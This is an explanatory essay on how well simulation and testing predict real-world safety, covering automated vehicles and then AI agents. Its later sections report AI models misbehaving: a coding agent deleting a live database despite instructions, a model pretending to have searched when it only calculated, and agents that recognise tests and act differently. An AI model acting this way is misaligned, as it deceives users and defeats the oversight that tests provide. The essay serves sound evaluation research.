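Suppose a car has to avoid a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. A simulator can vary the pedestrian's speed, the car's speed and the grip of the road over thousands of runs. On a track, engineers can repeat a few dozen of those runs with a moving dummy and compare the results. Driving on public roads may then reveal something nobody put into the simulator, such as pedestrians who step out, hesitate and turn back. According to guidance from the University of York, road testing remains necessary because simulation can demonstrate robust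 reactions to known triggers of dangerous behaviour but is much less useful for showing resilience to unknown ones.

Pooling the coverage of all three can hide gaps in validation. A manufacturer might fill a gap in its track tests, such as heavy snow, with a simulator that nobody has compared with real snow. The pooled coverage would look complete, but the simulated part would lie outside the domain of validation. A late proposal to amend the GTR, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, would help by requiring manufacturers to document each simulator's purpose and limits. An assessor could then use that record to reject the simulated snow.

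### What an assessor can test

The authority can also test the manufacturer's claims itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an explanation that the European Commission drafted for the guidance document, these confirmatory tests are chosen based on the automated feature, its operational domain and the scenarios in the safety case. The tests may be virtual if they stay within the simulator's capabilities. Another part of the guidance material lets assessors ask for more test evidence if they find a gap. They can also vary the starting conditions or the environment, including at the edge of the operational domain and beyond it.

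Scenarios that the assessor picks late in the process work like a final test that developers can reserve for checking a retrained controller. If the assessor draws 20 scenarios at random from those the manufacturer claims to have passed, and confirms all 20 passes, then with 95% confidence at most about 14% of the claimed passes are wrong. This gives only a weak bound on safety, but it is a reasonable check on the manufacturer's honesty and care.

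A confirmatory test in the manufacturer's own simulator can expose results that the manufacturer selected or reported wrongly, but finding errors in the simulator itself requires a physical test. The same late proposal would apply the GTR's detailed provisions on confirmatory track tests only when such tests are "conducted or required", which suggests that some assessments could omit them. The EU's existing regulation on driverless vehicles is stricter because it does not allow approval based on simulation alone.

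Several parts of the system are unfinished. The guidance document meant to help authorities in different countries interpret the rules the same way is still a draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, some weeks after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. Manufacturers will also have to explain their own method for determining what a competent and careful driver would do.

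In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed mismatches within Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs reports that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. A requirement may have little effect in practice if assessors have no instructions for checking it.

Some automated vehicles now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to deciding where to steer. Japan warns in a paper that it is hard to see how such a model reaches its decisions, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of a crash. Japan proposes identifying the issues before considering specific requirements. The working group that would draft those requirements has until January 2029, and its terms of reference call for technology-neutral rules. Regulation 185 will therefore apply to these vehicles before anyone has agreed whether they need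 additional tests.

### Reports from the road

Regulation 185 requires each vehicle to have a data recorder, and after approval the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles' performance and report on it. The draft guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for what counts as a critical occurrence.

Serious crashes are too rare to be the only safety signal, so regulators are also looking for earlier warning signs. The European Commission has tested some candidates on recordings of human driving that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Comparing a crash with a stretch of normal driving by the distance to the vehicle ahead would correctly rank the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. Using the time left before a collision at current speeds would do so 83.2% of the time.

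These scores are high enough for such measurements to be useful for monitoring a fleet, but not for judging single events, because crashes are so rare compared with normal driving that most alarms would still be false. The thresholds are also based on human drivers. A computer that reacts faster might safely follow at a distance that would be reckless for a person, and one that misinterprets its sensor data might crash after keeping a normal distance.

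Model updates are harder to regulate. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an audited "AI management system" covering data, training, testing and model changes, so that authorities would not have to reapprove the model after each update. Repeating a full approval for every minor change would be slow, and a good process is worth auditing. But developers have to revalidate the simulator for each retrained controller, and an audit could only confirm that they had done so.

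### Aviation sets a target first

The aviation target for large aeroplanes is no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death every three million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. Per hour, the aviation target is around 300 times stricter, though it applies to a single kind of failure and the road figure includes deaths from every cause.

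A learned controller has to fit into this system of targets and traceable code, but does not yet. The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 is still a draft, and its first issue will leave out reinforcement learning. EASA's draft concept paper includes reinforcement learning, but concept papers are non-binding guidance. EASA began formal rulemaking on trustworthy AI only in November 2025, when it published a first proposal for comment.

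In late 2026, a developer of a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning has no settled route to approval for a task where failure could be catastrophic. The most practical approach is to pair the learned part with a conventional monitor and fallback, and have the authority approve those. The road rules allow a learned driver onto public roads while some questions about it remain open, with monitoring to find what the tests missed. This may expose people to a driver that causes deaths, whereas the aviation approach delays a controller that might have saved lives.

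### Why test miles are not enough

It might seem simpler to drive the vehicle until its record speaks for itself. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far that would be. They asked how many miles a fleet would need to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The calculation is the rule of three again:

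3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to drive the required 275 million miles. If one person died in that time, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers.

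Even a test of 275 million miles would have limits as evidence of safety. The developers would have to leave the software unchanged for the years the test took, because miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. The miles would also have to resemble those in service, and a company can collect miles quickly by testing on wide, dry streets, where driving is easier. If the vehicle turned out to be worse than a human driver, the test would have killed people.

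Less serious events take fewer miles to assess. Kalra and Paddock used rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. After 3.9 million miles without an injury, a fleet could show that it matches the human injury rate. No large fleet will go that far without an injury, if only because other drivers run into it, but injuries are frequent enough for a comparison of rates to become informative within a few years. Deaths are too infrequent for this, as are the rare combinations of events that a safety case most needs to rule out.

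A company can simulate billions of miles to try to fill this gap, but the accuracy of the simulated fatality rate depends on how realistic the simulated crashes are, and nobody has enough real fatal crashes of automated vehicles to compare them with. The regulators' coverage requirements partly address this problem by directing effort towards difficult situations instead of mileage, but this approach doesn't estimate the overall fatality rate directly.

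### The crash record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven far enough without human drivers for some of these comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025, and compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's own safety researchers did the study, but it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

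For the human comparison group, the researchers used police-recorded crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles, excluding those on motorways, where Waymo did not then carry the public. They adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy central streets have more crashes per mile. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones, because people often fail to report minor crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report nearly all of its own.

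Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. For crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, the reduction was 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare in both groups. Waymo later extended the count to the 127 million miles driven by September 2025 and reported a reduction of about 90% in serious-injury crashes.

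This is strong evidence that the fleet injures fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same streets. But that average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. Regulation 185 requires the standard of a competent and careful driver, who would also crash less often than the average. How much less often is uncertain, and the published comparison does not test it.

The service record does not establish the fatality rate either. Even if nobody had died in 127 million miles, the 95% upper bound would have been 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. The true rate is probably much lower, given how few serious injuries there were, but that inference assumes the fleet's rare fatal errors are related to its more common minor ones.

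The record also covers only one company's vehicles in a few cities with mild winters. It cannot support the approval of another manufacturer's controller, and it only partly supports Waymo's own expansion to snowy cities. As with the drone in stronger gusts, no one has made the comparison in the new conditions.

### Stopped school buses

A fleet with a good crash record can still have a dangerous fault. In the United States, traffic must stop when a school bus stops on an ordinary street with its red lights flashing, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus while children were getting off. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation the next month. Austin's school district then reported 19 cases in which Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses since the start of the school year.

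Waymo updated its software, but according to the district, five of the cases occurred in November, after the company said that an update would resolve the problem. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. Nobody was injured in these cases.

A stopped school bus is a well-known hazard, and the developers would have no excuse for leaving it off a list. But that one scenario can include hundreds of different situations. The bus may be approaching or ahead, its lights may come on when the car is already alongside, and another vehicle may hide its stop sign. Under a coarse metric, one successful test would be enough to cover each listed hazard, but it would miss most of these situations. The first repair had the same weakness, because whatever tests it passed did not represent the situations the cars later met in Austin.

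The cases also did not appear in the crash statistics. If one illegal pass in several thousand ends with a child being hit, a fleet could make hundreds of them while its injury rate kept improving. Reporting thresholds based only on collisions and near misses would also have excluded these passes. In Austin the evidence came from school bus cameras, which neither the manufacturer nor the regulator owned.

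### The road as a laboratory

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that European law accepts this kind of discovery by design. He analyses the EU's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles, but Regulation 185 shares the features he criticises. He starts from the premise that nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how an automated vehicle will behave in open traffic, because some of its behaviour emerges only from interactions with other road users.

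In Eriksson's account, the law restricts each vehicle to an operational domain, requires tests of the whole system's behaviour instead of its components, and moves part of the testing onto public roads and into the period after sale. This last change removes the boundary between testing and deployment, so approval leaves the uncertainty unresolved. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology while the vehicles are in use, which makes the public subjects of an experiment with no fixed end.

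This is hard to dispute as a description. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic means that no authority can know a new vehicle's fatality rate before release. Any authority that approves one has therefore accepted some uncertainty on behalf of pedestrians who never agreed to the trial and who, unlike passengers, can't opt out by choosing another taxi.

The European Union justifies its additional requirements by the complexity of automated driving, and it wants evidence that the vehicle remains free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. Roads, software and the behaviour of other drivers all change after approval, so even a perfect test before approval would become outdated. Monitoring can also identify an unsafe vehicle long before deaths alone would.

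If a fleet were three times as dangerous as human drivers and the authority waited for 275 million miles of evidence on deaths, it could expect about nine deaths, compared with three for human drivers. If it counted injuries instead, it could expect 23 after only 10 million miles, compared with about eight for human drivers, a difference that chance would rarely explain. The fleet's expected number of deaths over those 10 million miles would be 0.3.

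The calculation depends on a small first release, an authority willing to stop it, and a danger that shows up as injuries, which the school-bus fault did not. Eriksson's criticism therefore applies most strongly to faults that are rare, severe and unlike anything in the reports, and much less to a general lack of driving skill.

Access to the data also matters. Regulation 185 relies mainly on manufacturers to monitor and report on their own vehicles. ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, an opinion piece from a road safety campaign group, argues that oversight of European road transport is fragmented between countries, which share too little data. It proposes an EU agency that would collect data on automated and assisted driving, investigate serious collisions independently and publish its findings. Such an agency would make it more likely that a fault found in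 one country is repaired in all of them and that other road users can read the results, but it would not reduce the uncertainty at the time of approval.

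## How well simulated tests predict the behaviour of AI agents

Developers of AI agents also have to release systems whose failures they can't fully predict. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and either pays or explains why it won't. Like the drone, it works in a closed loop, because its replies affect what the customer writes next and its refunds change the shop's records. Developers test such agents in several substitutes for the real environment:

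| Test environment | What is real | What is modelled | Comparisons with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox (an isolated computer or website) | Often the software itself | The people who use or judge the agent's work | Programmers have reviewed code that passed automated tests |
| Customers played by a language model | Very little | The customer, the company's records and its policy | People have played the same customers |
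| Simulated business | Very little | Demand, suppliers and delays | Agents have run real shops, but not in paired trials |
| Replayed conversations | Everything up to the replayed reply | Whatever happens after it, including the results of tools | A developer has checked its forecasts after release |

### Customers played by language models

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring), has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a written goal, such as exchanging an order. The agent talks to this customer, uses a database and has to follow the company's policy. A program then checks whether the database has ended up in the expected state.

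Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared how well GPT-5.2 performed as an agent with human and simulated customers. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its success rate reached 77.8% with the easiest simulated customers.

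Simulated customers made the agent's work easier than real ones did. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and it was polite more than three times as often as they were. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, and they used less accusing language. Testing an agent with them therefore gives little evidence of whether it can ask for missing details or deal with an angry customer.

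But unrealistic behaviour does not always distort the success rate. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, compared the success rates with simulated and real customers in each band, and averaged the differences. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average difference was 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. Yet GPT-4o's writing style scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's, while groups of people scored 87.4 against each other. In the terms Aljalbout and colleagues use for robots, this was a large reality gap but a small performance gap. The performance gap could be much larger, with the same simulated customers, for an agent that copes badly with curt messages.

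The choice of simulated customer can also change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the agent, GPT-4o, succeeded on 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues then compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to those it had completed in all five. The overall success rate was therefore 50% in simulation, and it was 45.2% with US participants. The difference was small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded in simulation but succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On tasks with a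 simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

Chance probably explains part of the error on the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task one time in five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row, so some of these tasks may have failed every time through bad luck. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%. The average for all the retail tasks was 68%, so tasks that scored 60% through bad luck should have gone better with people. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

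The size of the error also depended on the customers' dialect. Among US participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The average difference from the simulated results was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers. A customer-service agent's operational domain therefore has to include the people who will use the agent, and validating a simulated customer against one group does not validate it for another.

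Making simulated customers more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write instructions meant to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a real customer, and tested them on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average difference in success rates rose from 18 points to 29. The researchers recommend running all the tasks with simulated customers and having people repeat a smaller, varied subset. Prediction-powered inference could then correct the simulated average, as it did for robot arms.

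Developers also need to check whether the simulated customer follows its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the customer separately from the agent, and includes a case in which the customer gives its phone number before the agent asks for it, even though the task was meant to test whether the agent would ask. The most common failure by simulated customers has almost no effect on the agent's score, so developers who look only at that score are unlikely to notice it. *UserProxyBench* doesn't measure realism, though. A simulated customer can follow every instruction and still be far more patient than a real one.

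### Passing a test and passing review

The automatic check at the end of a task is a model too, because it stands in for someone's judgement of whether the agent did the job. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded. The participants said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes.

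If both figures use the same definition of success, the participants' verdicts differed from the program's in 47% of the conversations, even though the overall success rates were close (68% and 63.6%). Either verdict can be wrong, because the program may reject a reasonable solution that its designers did not expect, and a customer who talks the agent into a forbidden refund will probably be satisfied.

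In programming, the test environment can be almost entirely real, so the main thing to validate is the automatic check of the agent's work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The agent receives the project's code as it was when someone reported the problem and must write a fix, or patch, that passes a set of automated tests.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these tests with human review. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches by AI agents. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The patches covered 95 problems from three projects, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

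The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% approval would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval was about 24 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed.

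Some of the rejections were for poor style, and others were for patches that did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the software. The patches that broke other parts are the most relevant to safety, because the benchmark counts them as successes even though they would have done damage.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had only one attempt, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. Subtracting 24 points from the next model's score would therefore not be a reliable correction.

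### A simulated shop and a real one

Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for weeks. In Vending-Bench, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year, adds delays and suppliers who act against the agent's interests, and averages each model's score over five runs.

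Andon Labs and the AI developer Anthropic then set up a real shop, partly to see how the simulated results would carry over. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to people who asked for them, and for a time told customers to send payments to a nonexistent account. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15.

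The strangest failure began on 31 March, when the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. By the next morning, it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not explain what triggered this. Someone listing disturbances to test a shopkeeping agent would be very unlikely to include such an episode.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports better results in the second phase, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. But the agent was still easy to mislead. It was ready to sign a contract for the future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

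A test can mislead if it measures too little. After a second agent began acting as the shop's manager, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, which a test that counted only discounts would have recorded as a great improvement. But the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of an item.

Neither account compares the shop's results with a simulated score for the same model. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so the effect of each change is hard to isolate. The customers were unusual, since many were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick the agent. The shop itself was partly simulated in the first phase, when Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler and the agent's email tool could not send real emails.

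The shop therefore can't show how accurately Vending-Bench predicts profit. Like a tethered flight, it is useful for exposing problems that nobody thought to simulate. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) described using the operating histories of real cafes and shops to create repeatable tests. Such tests would have more realistic details, but a history contains customers' reactions only to the prices the shop charged. If a new agent doubles the price of coffee, the test's designers have to model how many people would still buy it.

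### Failed tools, altered interfaces and repeated runs

Developers can disturb an agent's environment much as they would add gusts and sensor noise to a simulated flight. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this with 15 models, and measured consistency and robustness separately from average success:

| Disturbance | Example for the refund agent | Nearest equivalent for the drone |
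|---|---|---|
| Failed tool | The order database does not respond | A sensor or motor fails |
| Altered interface | Dates arrive in a different format | The machine no longer matches the model |
| Reworded instruction | A customer asks for "my money back" instead of "a refund" | Sensor noise |
| Repeated run | The same request arrives again | Another landing in the same conditions |

The study used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the scoring key.

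Repeated runs matter because an average success rate can make an agent look more dependable than it is. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A shop that gave it eight refund requests a day would see at least one failure on most days.

Repeated runs of an agent on the same task may not be independent. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, so developers can't tell them apart by running each task once. But on a task chosen at random, A has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, and B has a 90% chance. B is also easier to deploy safely, because developers can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person.

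Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and calculated the consistency of the outcomes as

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Over many runs, agent B would score 1 and agent A would score 0.64. Five runs give slightly too high a score on average. An agent whose success was as random as a coin toss should score 0, but would average 0.2.

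Consistency between runs was low for all 15 models, even though the team turned off random word choice wherever the model allowed it. Small differences in how busy servers carry out the calculations can still change a word, and one changed word can change what the agent does next. Agents often chose the same types of action in each run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

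Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness as the success rate under a disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% when they reword its instructions would score 0.9. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or interfaces changed, but many scored noticeably lower when instructions were reworded. Across models released over 24 months, average success rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on GAIA.

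These scores are useful for comparing agents and finding weaknesses, but they don't predict failure rates in service. In the fault tests, the team introduced errors with a fixed probability of 20%, a figure it chose rather than measured in a real company's systems. As with the J-turn grid, the scores depend on the mix of test conditions. The protocol also leaves out combinations of disturbances, such as a failed tool during an unusual request.

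### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid artificial customers and invented tasks altogether. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method that starts with real ChatGPT conversations, from which the company has removed identifying details:

1. Choose conversations at random from the recent use of an existing model.
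2. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another language model to label any misbehaviour in that reply, and treat its frequency as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same labels to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Most other tests of agents lack the last step, which shows how accurate the forecast was. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates used for comparison, although it had updated the method after the model's release.

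Replay correctly predicted whether the real rate of a misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before, was right in 7. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for replay's accuracy runs from 64% to almost 100%. Developers also can't know before release which rates will change by that much.

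Williams and colleagues had preregistered a more demanding comparison, against a forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better on average. It did better for most rates that changed a lot and worse for most that barely changed. They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, but some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others, so even a forecast of no change could produce a high correlation.

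The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using the same model. Because the model and the mix of conversations matched real use, any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main fault was a technical difference in how it generated the replies, which it has since corrected. The corrected method still needs to be tested on another release.

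The forecasts also apply mainly to chat. The study of ChatGPT left out business customers, conversations with attached files, Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) and use through OpenAI's API. Much of the work companies give to agents falls into these categories, so the study did not validate the method for that work.

Real conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour is often available only to its developer. Williams and colleagues therefore tested whether outside researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check of a chatbot, but nobody has shown that this approach would work for agents.

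### Does replay avoid the need for a model of the world?

When a test replays messages that customers wrote, nobody has to model how customers write. Supporters of replay could argue that this makes the comparison with physical simulators irrelevant. They would be right about a single reply, where the new model has exactly the information it would have had in real use. Replay also gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

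The argument is weaker when an agent takes many steps. A drone's developers can replay a recorded gust to a new controller, because the wind doesn't depend on what the drone does, but they can't replay the recorded height readings, because the new controller would have flown the drone to different heights. Similarly, developers can replay a customer's first message to a new agent, but the customer's later messages depend on what the agent wrote. If the old agent asked for an order number and the new one offers a refund straight away, the recorded reply containing the order number no longer makes sense.

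Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply, and in early experiments they found no meaningful benefit from simulating more. One reply may be enough for counting offensive or deceptive replies in a chat, but an agent's worst action may come after hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones. Letting an untested agent use the real tools would be unsafe, so testers have to simulate what those tools would return.

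OpenAI's team simulated about 120,000 of its own employees' programming sessions, using a language model to imitate the tools' responses. The team gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to information on the network. A second language model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Before the tool simulator had this help, the figure was 11.6%.

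This is good evidence that the simulated sessions look realistic. But the tool simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, so the judge may overlook the simulator's errors. A plausible response can also be wrong in a way that matters. If the real system would have deleted a customer's records but the simulated one returns a believable error message, the test would miss the harm.

Small errors can also build up over many steps, as in the simulation lemma. If each simulated tool response has an independent 1% chance of differing from the real one in a way that changes the agent's next action, about 63% of sessions with 100 tool calls will contain at least one such difference. Replay reduces how much of the world developers have to model, but they still have to model the consequences of the agent's actions.

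### Predicting rare harmful acts

The existing comparisons support using simulated tests to rank agents and, with some human trials as a correction, to estimate their average success. For chat, replay can also roughly forecast misbehaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies. The refund shop may worry more about an agent that very rarely deletes the shop's order database. Rabanser and colleagues mention a real case in which a programming assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

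An agent's average success rate is a poor guide to how dangerous its failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time could be more dangerous than one that succeeds 85% of the time if the first sometimes deletes databases and the second fails only by refusing tasks.

Even a separate safety score can fail to distinguish rare serious violations from more frequent minor ones. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of runs that break a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. Minor violations have a severity of 0.25 and serious ones 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of runs would score 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. They advise developers to treat any fall in this score as a warning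 in itself and not to average the score with measures of other kinds of reliability.

There are also too few tests to rule out rare violations. If an agent committed no serious violation in five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks, the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious violations would be about 2% if all 130 runs were independent. If repeated runs of the same task always ended the same way, the 130 runs would amount to only 26 independent results, and the bound would be about 11%.

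Running more simulations would not reduce the sim-to-real gap, and trials with people are scarce. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 conversations with people. Even if the agent had done nothing harmful in any of them, we could conclude from the rule of three only that the rate of harmful acts was below about 0.6%. A shop with 10,000 refund requests a month could still see up to about 60 harmful acts a month at that rate.

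Replay lowers the bound much further because developers have so many real conversations. Still, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that replays more of the risky conversations. This works only if the recorded conversations include the kind of request that leads to the failure. If last year's agent had no access to the order database, developers can't use its conversations to estimate how often the new agent would delete the database.

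## AI agents that can tell a test from real use

A simulated test predicts real behaviour only if the agent acts the same way in both settings. A learned controller has little ability to act differently. The drone's network receives heights, speeds and tilts, and if the simulator produces the same readings as a real gust, the network returns the same command. Those readings may contain small traces of the simulator, such as noise that is too regular, but the network has no concept of a test, so it cannot treat them as signs of one.

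An AI agent's input contains more than the state of its task. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent to delete an account. The request, the policy and the order history could be identical in a test and in real use, but the test may also include an invented company name, an unusually tidy database or a customer who gives every detail at once. The agent has learned from a great deal of text about how people test AI models, so it can infer from such details that this is a test and act differently. A simulator can therefore reproduce everything that matters to the task and still give misleading results.

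Testers can remove some of these cues but probably not all of them. A safe test has to prevent real consequences, so an agent that checks whether its actions had any effect may notice that they had none.

### Recognition and changed conduct

Evaluation awareness distorts a test result only under two conditions. The agent has to suspect a test more often during tests than during real use, and it has to behave differently when it suspects one. Let a be the share of tests that the agent takes for tests, and b the share of real tasks that it takes for tests. Let h₁ be its rate of harmful acts when it believes it is in a test, and h₂ the rate when it believes the task is real. Then

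real rate − test rate = (a − b) × (h₂ − h₁)

Suppose the refund agent recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. It does something harmful in 0.01% of the conversations it judges to be tests and 0.1% of those it judges to be real. Its harm rate is then 0.028% in tests and 0.082% in real use, which is almost three times as high. If it recognised 99% of tests and still mistook 20% of real conversations for tests, its harm rate in real use would be more than seven times its rate in tests.

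If the agent behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, h₁ and h₂ are equal, and recognizing the test does not distort the result. The difference can also be negative. An agent that mistakes a test for a harmless game may behave worse in it than in real use, and the test then overestimates the danger.

The formula assumes that recognition does not depend on the kind of task. In practice, a test that tempts an agent to do something terrible may be easier to recognise than one that presents an ordinary refund request. The value of a would then be highest in tests for the worst behaviour, which are the tests that matter most.

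### How often models recognise tests

Most early measurements counted how often a model mentioned being tested in the reasoning it writes before it acts. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) includes other figures. Apollo found such reasoning in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model) describes a rise from 20% to 80% during training.

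These percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. They are also lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. They measure only a. A model that mentions tests in 20% of its test runs might also do so in 20% of its real work, which would make a − b zero.

Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which kind each one was. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the exchange served a real need or measured the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The team calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing gives 0.5.

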